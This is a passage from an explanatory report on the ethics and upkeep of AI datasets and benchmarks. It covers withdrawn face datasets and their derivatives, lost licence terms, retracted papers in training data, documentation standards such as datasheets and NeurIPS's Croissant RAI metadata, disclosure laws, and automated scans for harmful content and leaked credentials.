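Creators can limit the risk by keeping the most sensitive questions private and publishing more general ones instead. They can also share the full set only with researchers they have vetted, or run the test themselves and release only the scores. For sensitive datasets, *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* recommends considering each request for access individually, because creators can't enforce terms of use once other people have a copy.

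Keeping a benchmark secret makes its errors harder to find. Outsiders found the wrong answers in MedCalc-Bench because they could download it. If a private benchmark of dangerous knowledge has a similar share of errors, a model might appear less dangerous than it is, and nobody outside the team could tell. Giving a few independent specialists confidential access would reduce that risk without publishing the questions.

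### Are these ethical problems or just mistakes?

A sceptic could say that most of this is ordinary quality control, because garbled text and a miscalculated medical score are mistakes to correct. Calling them ethical problems might send them to the wrong people, since an ethics reviewer usually can't recalculate a stroke risk. Conference ethics reviewers already receive many flags that turn out not to concern ethics.

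The objection is right about many of the faults. The duplicate questions that AlQadi and colleagues removed from MizanQA distorted a score but probably hurt nobody. The objection is less convincing when a mistake affects how a system treats people. A wrong answer in a film quiz and one in a medical test may have the same cause and the same fix, but only the medical error could teach a model to miscalculate a patient's risk. The medical test's creators therefore have a stronger duty to look for such errors before release and to warn users about the ones they can't rule out.

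Other harms can exist in data that has no errors. A photograph filed under a slur may match WordNet's definition of the word, and a question built on a stereotype can be grammatical, clear and easy to score. If a benchmark contains dangerous knowledge, correcting its errors makes it more useful to an attacker.

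## What happens to a dataset after it has passed review?

Even a reviewer who catches every harm described so far can judge a dataset only as it exists on the day of the review, and only for the uses people have in mind then. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is a set of news photographs that researchers released in 2007 to test whether software could tell if two pictures show the same person. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) traced its later use in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*. In 2010 the best software was right 84.5% of the time on the easiest version of the test, which was too low for commercial use. Accuracy later reached 99.9%, and companies began to advertise their LFW scores. On the dataset's website, 3 of the 38 results added before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. A disclaimer added to the site in 2019 warned people not to conclude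 from LFW that software is suitable for any commercial purpose. The photographs had stayed the same, but a reviewer in 2007 could hardly have weighed the risks of products that didn't work yet.

The law can change as well. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, took effect in May 2018 and lets people withdraw their consent to the use of their personal data. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) advises creators to keep rechecking the legal position, since the consequences can extend beyond the data. In one American settlement, the photo company Ever had to delete the pictures of users who had deactivated their accounts and the models it had developed with users' photos.

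Some datasets change without anyone editing them. LAION-5B consists of links to images, and whoever controls a linked address can replace the image there. Two people who download the dataset a year apart may therefore get different images, and neither set exactly matches what a reviewer would have seen before release. One advantage of links is that someone who deletes a photo from their own website also keeps it out of later downloads.

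### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Creators sometimes respond to criticism by withdrawing a dataset. Peng and colleagues checked how well this worked for two datasets from 2016. DukeMTMC contained video of people on Duke University's campus and was used to test whether software could track them from camera to camera. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of about 10 million pictures of people labelled as celebrities, though many of them were not well known. In 2019, critics reported that companies tied to mass surveillance were using both datasets, and the creators took them offline that April.

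The university's ethics review board had set conditions for the DukeMTMC project, but the released dataset didn't meet them. Its creators later apologised for breaking the board's guidelines by filming outdoors instead of indoors and by sharing the data without protections.

To measure continued use, Peng and colleagues collected papers that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M, LFW or their known derivatives. A derivative here is a dataset made from an earlier one, or a model trained on it. One of the researchers then read a sample of 946 papers and recorded which data each had used. The sample contained these uses of the two withdrawn datasets in papers published in 2020:

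| How the paper got the data | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derivative dataset | 72 | 17 |
| Model trained on the data | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

The sample covered about a fifth of the papers on these two datasets, so the full totals were probably around 365 and 270. Even these are likely too low, because nobody has a complete list of derivatives. However, some of the research must have started before the withdrawal and only been published in 2020. An earlier count by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after the takedown. Peer reviewers had approved many of them for leading conferences.

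Most of the DukeMTMC uses (63) involved a single derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, a cropped version that remained available after the original was withdrawn. The creators had simply taken down their website, and their apology appeared in the student newspaper, which computer scientists in other countries were unlikely to see. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". Less than two months later, according to Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, someone uploaded it to Academic Torrents, which also hosted NudeNet.

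Derivatives can also introduce new harms. Of the 41 that Peng and colleagues examined, 21 made a new and ethically questionable application possible, and seven added labels for traits such as gender, race or "attractiveness". One derivative added face masks to the photographs of people in LFW, to help software recognise people whose faces are partly covered. Critics object that some people cover their faces to avoid being recognised. Someone reviewing the original photographs would not have seen the added labels or masks.

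It isn't always clear whether the reasons for withdrawing a dataset also apply to datasets derived from it. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular image benchmarks drawn from Tiny Images, stayed in use after that dataset's creators withdrew it. The benchmarks' categories are ordinary things such as ships and frogs, so they don't contain the slurs that helped discredit Tiny Images. But CIFAR-100 also has categories for men, women and babies, and the complaint about missing consent applies just as much to those pictures.

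### How licence terms get lost

The terms of DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and ImageNet prohibited commercial use. Peng and colleagues checked whether the derivatives they could find had the same restriction.

| Derivatives | Number with a non-commercial term |
|---|---|
| Datasets made from DukeMTMC | 4 of 4 |
| Datasets made from MS-Celeb-1M | 4 of 7 |
| Collections of models trained on MS-Celeb-1M | 3 of 21 |
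| Collections of models trained on ImageNet | 3 of 12 |

The DukeMTMC licence required derivatives to carry the same terms, which may explain its perfect score. Microsoft's licence banned distributing derivatives, which suggests that none of the seven datasets should have been online. But the licence had disappeared along with the website, and later users could find it only in an archive.

The restriction was most often missing from models. Of the 18 MS-Celeb-1M model collections without it, nine had a licence that allows commercial use and nine had no licence. Someone who downloads one of these models may never learn that the people who released the photographs had set limits. Lawyers may disagree about whether the terms for a photograph apply to a model trained on it. One commenter on a discussion site wrote that nearly everyone assumes they don't, "because it would be extremely inconvenient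 if they did". Peng and colleagues call their evidence on commercial use anecdotal.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Those counts are six years old. Under NeurIPS's *Code of Ethics*, authors should confirm with a dataset's creators that it is still available for use, and should not use one its creators have taken down except to audit or critique it. That rule covers only papers submitted to NeurIPS, and journals have had more recent cases.

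In 2019, a retired engineer collected more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces from the web, labelled half of the children autistic, and put the dataset on Kaggle, a data-sharing site owned by Google. Kaggle had removed it by May 2022 for violating the site's terms. The engineer then uploaded the files to Google Drive, and two other Kaggle users posted what appear to be copies. *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* (The Transmitter, 2025) counted at least 90 publications that cite some version of the dataset, although some of them may predate its removal from Kaggle. The publisher Springer Nature concluded that the images lacked ethical approval and consent, and that the data were unreliable. It had retracted 38 publications by March 2026, according to *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

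Long use can also make a bad dataset look respectable. The statisticians Alexander Gibson and Adrian Barnett identified 124 papers with medical prediction models built on two Kaggle datasets of unknown origin, one about stroke and one about diabetes. Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports that both contained thousands of duplicated patient records. When Gibson and Barnett raised concerns about one paper, an author replied with a list of 25 other articles that had used the same data. The journal retracted the paper anyway, because the authors couldn't explain where the data came from. Another 86 review articles cite papers from this group. Barnett calls this "a kind of laundering effect", since few readers of a review check the data.

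Corrections can fail to reach copies even when the original publisher announces them properly. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that peS2o, a large collection of research papers for training language models, still contained 12,229 of the 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, or about one in three. In 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Anyone who writes benchmark questions from such a collection could easily mark a retracted finding as the correct answer.

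### How authors publish new datasets

Creators can properly correct or withdraw a dataset only if they have published it in a way that allows this. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices*, examined 238 papers that had passed peer review for the conference's Datasets and Benchmarks track: all 73 dataset papers from 2021, all 85 from 2022, and a random 80 of the 193 from 2023.

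More than half of the papers (136) used data that someone else had already collected. Many were vague about how the data was obtained, filtered or selected, which makes it hard to trace an item back to its source if the source later withdraws it. New labels could also be hard to trace, since 13 of the 41 papers that hired online crowd workers didn't name the platform.

Most often, papers kept their datasets on a personal or laboratory website (44 papers), and another 32 used Google Drive. Neither is a reliable way to tell users what has changed between versions. Thirty-four papers used Zenodo, a research archive that records versions and gives each dataset a permanent identifier. A few links in the papers no longer worked, so Wu and colleagues had to search for those datasets elsewhere.

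Only 96 papers (40%) discussed ethics, potential harms or broader impacts. Some of the others may have had little to discuss, for instance if their data wasn't about people. Papers that discussed privacy mostly described removing identifying details, and Wu and colleagues found little about what researchers owe the people whose data they keep. About half of the papers included a datasheet, and the share did not rise steadily over the three years (48%, 62% and 53%).

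Wu and colleagues found no licence for 36 of the papers, though their table gives 30. Other authors issued a licence for material that wasn't entirely theirs. MineDojo, for example, combines content from YouTube, Reddit and a Minecraft wiki, each with its own terms, under new licences. These problems are probably more common in the field as a whole, because researchers are asked for more documentation in this track than in most places where they publish.

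NeurIPS has since tightened its rules. Its *2026 Evaluations & Datasets Hosting Guidelines* require authors to provide machine-readable metadata with their datasets, and an earlier version recommended Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML as hosts. This should reduce the number of datasets on personal websites. But Kaggle hosted the stroke and autism data, and it told Retraction Watch that it relies on users to report where their data came from.

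### What upkeep requires

Someone responsible for the dataset has to be reachable years later. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026) describes an attempt to collect 134 datasets from research on lie detection. The researchers found 46 of them online and wrote to the 82 authors responsible for the rest. Only eleven replied, even with reminders, and the team obtained three more datasets. A person asking those authors to delete a recording would probably have found them no easier to reach. Researchers change jobs, so an institution or archive is a safer maintainer than a doctoral student.

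Few datasets seem to be updated after release. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (2025), a survey of datasets of software defects, found that 76.2% were still available but had never changed, 11.9% had been updated, and 6.6% were no longer available. Some of the unchanged datasets may have needed no correction, but probably not all of them.

Each change to a dataset needs a version number and a written record, and researchers need to name the version they used in their papers. Peng and colleagues couldn't work out which dataset a paper had used in 42 of 446 cases, often because the paper's authors had confused a dataset with one of its derivatives. If a maintainer withdraws version 1 because of a privacy problem, readers need to know whether a result came from version 1 or from a cleaned copy.

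People who find a problem, or find themselves in the data, need a way to report it and a date by which they can expect an answer. The person who reported a suspicious LAION-5B caption waited seven months. The dataset's creator also shouldn't have the final say on a report. When a Kaggle user asked about consent for the autism photographs, the dataset's creator answered that the images were public and added, "You sir are way off base." A maintainer could instead send disputed requests to someone outside the project and hide the item until that person decides.

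Creators should plan how they would withdraw a dataset before they need to. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues propose a public report covering the reasons for the withdrawal, how and when it will happen, any affected derivatives, and how to appeal. The timetable depends on the harm, so dangerous material can come down before an appeal is decided. The report should also state plainly what users must do. The creators of Tiny Images asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies, but Duke's researchers and Microsoft made no such request when they withdrew theirs.

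A notice on a website reaches only those who visit it. In a hypothetical example from Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, a laboratory can email everyone who downloaded its dataset because it kept their addresses. Most real benchmarks don't have such a list. Nearly all the datasets in the review by Wu and colleagues were open to direct download, and only 20 papers' authors approved requests by hand. Simple registration would be enough for sending notices, but it would make access less convenient and require keeping personal data about users. Notices still wouldn't reach people who got the data through a copy, unless the terms required anyone who makes a derivative to register it and pass notices on.

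### Keeping scores comparable

Removing items changes the scores of every model already tested. Suppose model A answers 800 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly, and model B answers 790. The maintainer then removes 50 questions, of which A had answered 45 correctly and B 30. A now has 755 out of 950 (79.5%) and B has 760 (80.0%), so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

This calculation is possible only if someone has kept each model's result on each question. If only A's published total of 800 is known, its new score could be anywhere from 78.9% (if it got all 50 removed questions right) to 84.2% (if it got them all wrong). Researchers could run the models again, but older commercial models may no longer be available. The easiest solution is for evaluators to save each result with its item number from the start, and for maintainers never to reuse an item number.

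Madry Lab's *platinum-bench*, a collection of test questions, is a simple example of how to do part of this. When its maintainers rejected some mathematics questions, they kept the rows in the file, set the target answer to "None", and recorded the change in the file's public history. This works for faulty questions, but a private photograph has to be deleted, leaving only its number. Illegal images need precautions like those LAION took with the cleaned version of its dataset.

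Withdrawing a dataset without a plan can be disruptive. In January 2025, the education company Art of Problem Solving (2025) sent Hugging Face a copyright complaint about MATH, a widely used benchmark of competition problems, which it said had come from its own teaching platform. Hugging Face disabled access, which broke the tests in a popular evaluation program that downloaded the questions from there. In a GitHub discussion involving the user Chenxi622, one person planned to write a custom fix, and another was still complaining about the broken tests in February. If each laboratory writes its own fix, they may end up with slightly different tests under the same name.

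Researchers probably also keep using faulty versions because they want to compare new results with old ones. Up to 10% of the test images in the CIFAR benchmarks have duplicates among the training images, so a model can get those right by memorizing them. Researchers released a corrected version called ciFAIR, but others kept using the original. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues blame scattered hosting and poor communication. A researcher who knows about the problem also has a reason to keep using the old test if they want to compare a new model with ten years of published scores. Reporting scores on both versions for a year or two would make the change easier, as long as the removed items are only wrong and not harmful.

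Maintaining a dataset takes work that brings little reward. Dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that the field already undervalues making datasets, and that expecting long-term care could discourage people from making them. A small benchmark needn't take much work to maintain, since the work is mostly reading an inbox and publishing an occasional correction. If even that is too much, Luccioni, Corry and colleagues think it may be better to withdraw a dataset carefully than to maintain it badly.

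### Withdrawal and later audits

Withdrawal can also destroy evidence. Companies may still use models trained on a dataset after its creators have deleted it, and outsiders then can't check what those models learned from. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen raised this concern, and Luccioni, Corry and colleagues suggest keeping a restricted copy, with written rules about who may see it and why. Most institutions can't keep such a copy of abuse images. If a benchmark has offensive labels, an archive could keep the labels available to auditors and delete the photographs.

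The public history of a dataset matters too. After The Transmitter asked Google about the autism photographs, the two copies disappeared from Kaggle, along with the comments in which the creator had shared his new link. Deleting the link made sense, but the comments were part of the record of how the photographs had spread. Hugging Face kept a better record for MATH. Its *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset* still describes the benchmark, with a notice that access is disabled and a link to the reason.

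## What should a dataset's documentation record?

People who download a dataset often can't reach its creators, so the documentation may be the only evidence of where the items came from, what the creators checked and what they left out. CDT (2024), an American technology policy group, notes that an organisation's compliance staff can also use documentation to check whether a planned use meets legal requirements.

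### The main formats

In the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet that describes its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the same for datasets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2020). They wanted creators to think about their choices while they could still change them, and users to have enough information to judge whether a dataset suits their purpose. They therefore recommend that creators read all the datasheet's questions before collecting any data, and they oppose generating the answers automatically.

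Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements for language data. According to a Virginia General Assembly brief on AI training data, these include why the creators chose the texts, which variety of the language the texts contain and who annotated them. Knowing the variety would help someone using an Arabic benchmark, where the right answer may depend on the country. Information about the annotators can also show whether any of them was likely to recognise a slur in a particular dialect.

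Dataset nutrition labels record less than a datasheet. So did Google's first data card, released with Open Images, although a later format of the same name covers 31 themes. Short formats are easier to fill in and compare, but a summary can't include problems that the dataset's creators haven't discovered. Prabhu and Birhane found that Open Images contained photographs of children taken without consent. The audit cards they proposed would at least report what an audit had found.

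Croissant is a format for describing a dataset in a file that software can read. The *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), from the AI industry consortium MLCommons, adds 20 fields on responsible AI (RAI), including the number of labels per item, the annotators' demographics and the maintenance plan. A program could use such fields to list, for example, every dataset whose creators declare that it contains health information. MLCommons wants software to record as much of this information as possible automatically, which is close to what Gebru and colleagues warned against. Automation works well for dates and file sizes, but it doesn't prompt a dataset's creators to think about consent.

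### What a datasheet asks

A datasheet has seven sections, which follow the life of a dataset. These are the questions that matter most for test data, in shortened form.

| Section | Questions |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Who made and funded the dataset, and for what task? |
| Composition | What larger collection do the items come from, and do they represent it? Are there errors, duplicates or links to outside material? Can anyone identify the people in the data? |
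| Collection process | How did the creators get the data? Did the people in it know and agree, and can they withdraw? Was there an ethical review? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did the creators change or remove, and did they keep the raw data? |
| Uses | What should nobody use the dataset for? |
| Distribution | What licence applies, and do third parties restrict the data? |
| Maintenance | Whom can users contact, where are corrections listed and what happens to old versions? |

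Auditors need the first answer to judge validity, because they can't check whether a test measures the right thing without knowing what its creators wanted to measure. The question about raw data matters for labels because, if the creators kept each annotator's answer, an auditor can see how many people objected to an item that the final dataset labels "safe".

Gebru and colleagues tested drafts with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were in a separate section, so the final version spreads them across the other sections. After feedback from lawyers, Gebru and colleagues also stopped asking whether a dataset complies with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. For example, a dataset's creator can describe the notice that people received without deciding whether it satisfied European law.

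"Datasheets for Datasets" words its questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. The question about ethical review, for example, asks for a description of the process, its outcome and a link to supporting documents. People can still answer without elaborating, as the "No" in MANBench's datasheet shows. Even a full answer may reveal little about the items, because it can describe how a board approved the research plan without saying how many items anyone read.

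Gebru and colleagues don't regard a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains or as evidence that it measures what it should. One of their two sample datasheets is for Labeled Faces in the Wild, which they chose largely because its creators had documented it well. This documentation didn't prevent companies from advertising their scores on the dataset.

### The NeurIPS requirement

NeurIPS already required a Croissant file with dataset submissions. This year it also made responsible AI (RAI) metadata compulsory, as the track's chairs announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026). The NeurIPS hosting guidelines list eight required fields, and omitting them may be grounds for rejection.

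| Field | What authors should state |
|---|---|
| Data limitations | Known gaps and quality problems, and uses to avoid |
| Data biases | Which groups or situations have too many or too few examples, and how this may affect models |
| Personal or sensitive information | Whether the data include details such as age, health, location or religious beliefs |
| Data use cases | What the data are meant to measure, the evidence that they do so, and the uses for which there is no such evidence |
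| Social impact | Possible benefits and harms, including misuse, and any safeguards |
| Synthetic data | Whether the dataset contains artificially generated data |
| Source datasets | Web addresses of any datasets from which this one derives |
| Provenance activities | Who or what collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and how, with agreement scores if available |

The source field would make derivatives much easier to find than they were for Peng and colleagues, if authors filled it in honestly. The field on use cases covers validity, which Gebru and colleagues left outside the scope of a datasheet.

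The metadata file has no separate fields for consent, upkeep or ethics review. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for completing the file, partly makes up for this. It includes instructions for authors to give the legal and ethical basis for including personal information and, for medical data, to state whether an ethics review took place and its outcome. FAIR²'s *Croissant RAI* describes another metadata scheme, which has a separate field for ethics review.

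Authors can test their file with an online validator. According to NeurIPS, it checks that the file is valid JSON (a common text format for structured data), that it follows the Croissant schema, that the required RAI fields are present and that software can load the records in a reasonable time. These checks cannot establish whether an entry is true, or even in the right field. MLCommons' own examples contain two errors that a program would accept if it only looked for text in each field. The specification recommends values such as "Web Scraping" or "Surveys" for the type of data collection, but in an example about satellite images of burn scars, that field contains the number and size of the images. Another example gives the name of DICES-350, the collection of 350 chatbot conversations, as "DICES-30".

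In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) describes an automated report that checks whether links work and metadata are present, but it tells reviewers to judge for themselves whether the documentation is adequate. Reviewers should report empty or placeholder text, which can get a paper rejected without full review. For datasets larger than 4 GB, the track's call for papers also requires a small sample so that reviewers can inspect the quality of the data (NeurIPS, 2026). The call doesn't require the sample to be random, so authors could pick their best items.

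The following example is invented. It shows two entries for the personal-information field of a benchmark made from 500 posts on a health forum.

| Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|
| The posts may contain some personal information. Experts reviewed the data to ensure privacy. | All 500 posts discuss the writer's health, and 118 name a town. A script deleted usernames. Two of us then read every post and deleted 9 names that the script had missed. We searched the web for a sentence from each of 50 random posts and found the original of 31, so many writers remain identifiable. We did not ask them for consent. Our university's review board ruled the project exempt in March 2026. |

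Both entries would pass the validator, but a reader of the second can estimate that a web search would find the originals of about 300 of the 500 posts, and may decide not to use the benchmark.

The second entry also makes its authors look worse. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can expose an organisation to legal risk, which gives authors a reason to be vague. NeurIPS tries to counter this by telling reviewers to generally reward authors for being open about limitations.

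### How well datasets are documented

The best measurements of documentation quality here predate the new rule. *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) assessed 60 datasets from the 2021 to 2023 conferences. It used the first 30 to develop and test a scoring rubric, and the other 30, ten from each year, for its main results.

The rubric has 18 elements in five categories: scope, ethics and reflection, the data pipeline, data quality, and data management. For each element, reviewers first decide whether a dataset meets a minimum standard. If it does, they give it full, partial or no credit for a standard of excellence. Two reviewers scored each of the final 30 datasets, and their median agreement was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They could change their scores after discussing disagreements, so two people working separately might agree less.

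Of the 30 datasets, the best documented met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst met 39%. Every dataset stated its purpose, and 93% met the minimum standard for describing how the data were collected, processed and annotated. All 30 failed on two elements because none estimated the environmental footprint of making the dataset or stated how its authors' backgrounds might have shaped it.

The importance of those two failures is debatable. A set of mathematics questions can be usable without a statement about its authors' backgrounds, though such a statement could be informative for a hate speech dataset. Every dataset failed both elements, so none could score above 16 out of 18, or 89%, and the dataset that scored 86% missed almost nothing else.

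The ethics results are more worrying for anyone relying on an ethics review. Fewer than 20% of the papers got even partial credit for excellence on ethics. Papers that documented informed consent tended to include only what the conference checklist required. Documentation was also often impossible to verify. For example, one dataset's creators described the videos they had taken screen captures from, but gave nobody else a way to see those videos.

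| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of minimum standards met | 78% | 67% | 61% |
| Median share of excellence standards fully met | 29% | 25% | 13% |

Scores fell even though the conference had tightened its requirements. The sample had only ten datasets per year, so this is weak evidence of a real decline, and Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that they found no improvement. They also report that use of datasheets and similar formats fell from 80% to 50%. The larger review by Wu and colleagues found datasheets in only about half of the papers and no such fall, so the 80% may be due to the small sample, the broader range of formats that Bhardwaj and colleagues counted, or both.

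Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest appointing reviewers specifically for documentation. In the later rounds, an assessment took about an hour on average. At that rate, one person would have needed about five weeks to assess all 193 dataset papers that the track published in 2023. That seems manageable for a conference of this size, although none of that time would go to checking the items themselves.

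### Disclosure laws

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. The law lists twelve items to disclose, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the collection period, any cleaning, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). It also applies to companies that fine-tune or substantially modify a model, according to *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026). It exempts some systems for security, aircraft operation and national defence.

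AB 2013 appears to cover some evaluation data, because it defines training to include testing and validation by the developer. Under a literal reading, a company that tests its own chatbot on a benchmark must include the benchmark in its summary. A university that only publishes the benchmark doesn't have to, since it isn't the developer of the system. None of the twelve items required in the summary concerns consent or ethics review.

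The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* calls this a neglected provision that could do more for transparency than anything so far. The requirement covers training content, so it probably doesn't apply to a benchmark that a company uses only for testing.

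Early disclosures have given little detail. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) cites OpenAI's summary under the Californian law. The summary names broad categories such as public internet sources, licensed datasets and user data, so a copyright holder can't tell from it whether a particular work is included. xAI challenged the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March, and xAI is appealing.

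*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in data transparency laws. The required facts may be too general for the law's purpose, there may be no way to check them, and publishing them may not change what companies do. For example, someone who wants to know whether a model's training data include their medical record needs some way to search the data, not just a statement that the data include personal information.

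Documentation is easier to check for a public benchmark, because anyone can compare it with the items. If a datasheet states that the images contain no faces, a single image showing a face can disprove it. Statements about consent or annotators' pay remain hard to check, and Shen and colleagues expect that errors in them may be discovered only if someone involved complains.

### ETSI's data-quality metrics

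ETSI, a European standards organisation, takes a more quantitative approach. Its *Data Solutions (DATA); Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) defines 18 metrics. Markovic (2026) sorts them into four groups in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*.

| Group | Examples of metrics |
|---|---|
| Basic quality | Completeness, accuracy, consistency, uniqueness |
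| Usability | Availability, traceability, timeliness |
| Fairness | Representation bias, measurement bias |
| Privacy | Anonymity, confidentiality |

Completeness, for instance, is the number of values present divided by the number required. In ETSI's example, five records from a pump should contain 25 values but have only 22, so completeness is 88%.

ETSI tried some of the metrics on American census data that researchers have long used to predict people's incomes. Four details (age, race, sex and country) were enough to identify some individuals. This result is useful in a datasheet because it describes a specific privacy risk instead of making a general remark about privacy. About 31% of the men in the data were high earners, compared with 11% of the women, which ETSI treats as a warning sign of bias. This gap is harder to interpret because it could accurately reflect unequal incomes, so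 a user would still need to know how the census data were selected and what a model would do with them.

The metrics can be applied to evaluation data as well as training data, and ETSI mentions data for validating and evaluating models. ETSI published them in a non-binding technical report and recommends turning them into a formal standard later. The list has no metric for consent, so a dataset of photographs taken without permission could score well on most of it.

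### Are the contents enough?

Orr argues that even a much more detailed list of a dataset's contents would leave out what matters most, which is why the creators included them and what they considered and rejected. He also objects that documentation often turns a messy process into a tidy story after the fact, which hides the points at which someone could have decided differently. Orr and Crawford had earlier interviewed dataset creators for *The social construction of datasets*, and the creators described relying on shortcuts to compile data and judge its quality.

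Suppose a hate speech benchmark's creators record in its datasheet that they removed all posts shorter than ten words, but not why. A reader might assume that short posts were mostly spam. But if the creators removed them because annotators disagreed about them, they removed the hardest cases and made the test easier, and a reader who knew the reason could object.

Disclosing a dataset's contents matters because many other checks depend on it. ODI, a British institute that promotes open data, points out that missing documentation makes it harder for researchers and lawmakers to deal with bias, harmful content and privacy risks. Facts about contents and sources are also easier to verify than a creator's reasons, since creators may be sincere but wrong about their own motives. Shen and colleagues criticise current laws but call disclosure a necessary first step towards protecting personal information.

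Orr's criticism is therefore a better argument for adding reasons to documentation than for dropping lists of contents. The datasheet questions by Gebru and colleagues already cover some reasons, such as why a sample doesn't represent the collection it came from. The easiest way to avoid an account that is tidier than what happened is probably to keep a dated log while building the dataset, with a line for each important decision that gives the alternatives and the reason. The log would also record changes of plan, which people tend to forget by the time they write the paper.

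### How to document the review itself

A paper that mentions an expert review should include enough detail for readers to judge how much the review could have found:

- who the reviewers were, what relevant expertise and languages they had, and whether they had helped to make the dataset or worked for its creators
- which version they reviewed, when, and whether they saw the labels and sources as well as the items
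- how many items each person read, out of how many, and how the team chose them
- the written criteria and instructions
- how many items each reviewer flagged before any discussion, and how many they flagged in common
- what problems they found, including cases on which they still disagreed
- what the team removed, changed or kept, and whether anyone searched the unread items for the same problems
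- the reviewers' recall, if the team measured it

The public version should give counts of dangerous or private items without identifying them, so that it doesn't lead people to the items.

All of this can fit in a paragraph. Here is another invented example, in which the team did not measure recall:

> In May 2026, a privacy lawyer and a linguist, neither of them an author, separately read the same 600 items, chosen at random from the 10,000 in version 1.0. They saw the labels and sources and used the five questions in our appendix. The lawyer flagged 9 items and the linguist 8, and both flagged 5 of the same items. After discussion, they agreed that 8 items revealed a private person's address or telephone number. We removed all 8. Nobody has searched the other 9,400 items.

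A less careful paper could describe the same work as "Experts reviewed the dataset, and we removed all the harmful items they found." The longer version lets a reader calculate that 1.3% of the sampled items were harmful, which suggests that about 125 more remain among the 9,400 unread items. The sample is small, so the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 245, and it would be higher if the reviewers missed any harmful items. The reader can also calculate that the reviewers agreed on 98.8% of items but had a kappa of only 0.58. The team should next search the unread items for addresses and telephone numbers.

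## What do automated scans catch, and what do they miss?

A program could search the 9,400 unread items in that last example for telephone numbers within seconds. It would find every number in a format its programmer had thought of, but miss one spelled out in words. Addresses would be harder, because they vary more and a museum's address looks much like a private person's.

### How the scans work

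| Scan | How it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Compares each file's fingerprint with those of known files | Any file that isn't on the list |
| Pattern matching | Searches text for a fixed form, such as an email address | Information in an unexpected form |
| Trained detector or classifier | Learns from labelled examples to locate faces or names, or to score an item for nudity or toxic language | Items unlike the examples |
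| Credential scanner | Searches for the formats of passwords and access keys, then tests whether they still work | Passwords without a recognisable format |
| Nearest-neighbour search | Ranks items by their similarity to a known bad one | Bad items unlike the known one |
| AI agent | Reads a task together with its answer and grading program, and looks for contradictions | Facts that aren't in the files |

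A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The exact hashes that LAION used can't match an altered copy of an image, but a perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes the image, so it also catches many altered copies.

Pattern matching works best on data with a strict structure. A payment card number ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, so a program can reject nine out of ten random digit strings of the right length, but it wrongly flags the tenth. Names have no such structure, so tools for finding personal data also use a trained model to predict from the surrounding words whether "Rose" is a person or a flower.

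Classifiers produce many false alarms when the harm is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the 20 harmful images in a benchmark of 10,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 18 harmful images and about 100 harmless ones, so its precision is about 15%. The scan is still useful, because a person has about 118 images to check instead of 10,000. About one in seven of those is harmful, so the reviewer is less likely to get used to answering "nothing here".

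Nearest-neighbour search, which Thiel used on LAION-5B, compares numerical summaries of the items and needs at least one confirmed bad item to start from.

### Leaked credentials on Hugging Face

In 2026, Truffle Security, which sells a credential scanner, ran it on every public dataset on Hugging Face. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the scan covered 187 million files and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets.

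The average file is about 41 megabytes. As plain text, that would be roughly 7 million words, which would take a person more than 450 hours to read. Checking only a sample would have missed most of these credentials, and each one is a danger until its owner cancels it.

The company has a commercial interest in alarming results, but its total is fairly reliable because it tested whether the keys opened accounts. Few other harms can be tested so clearly. The total covers every kind of public dataset, so it can't be used as a rate for benchmarks.

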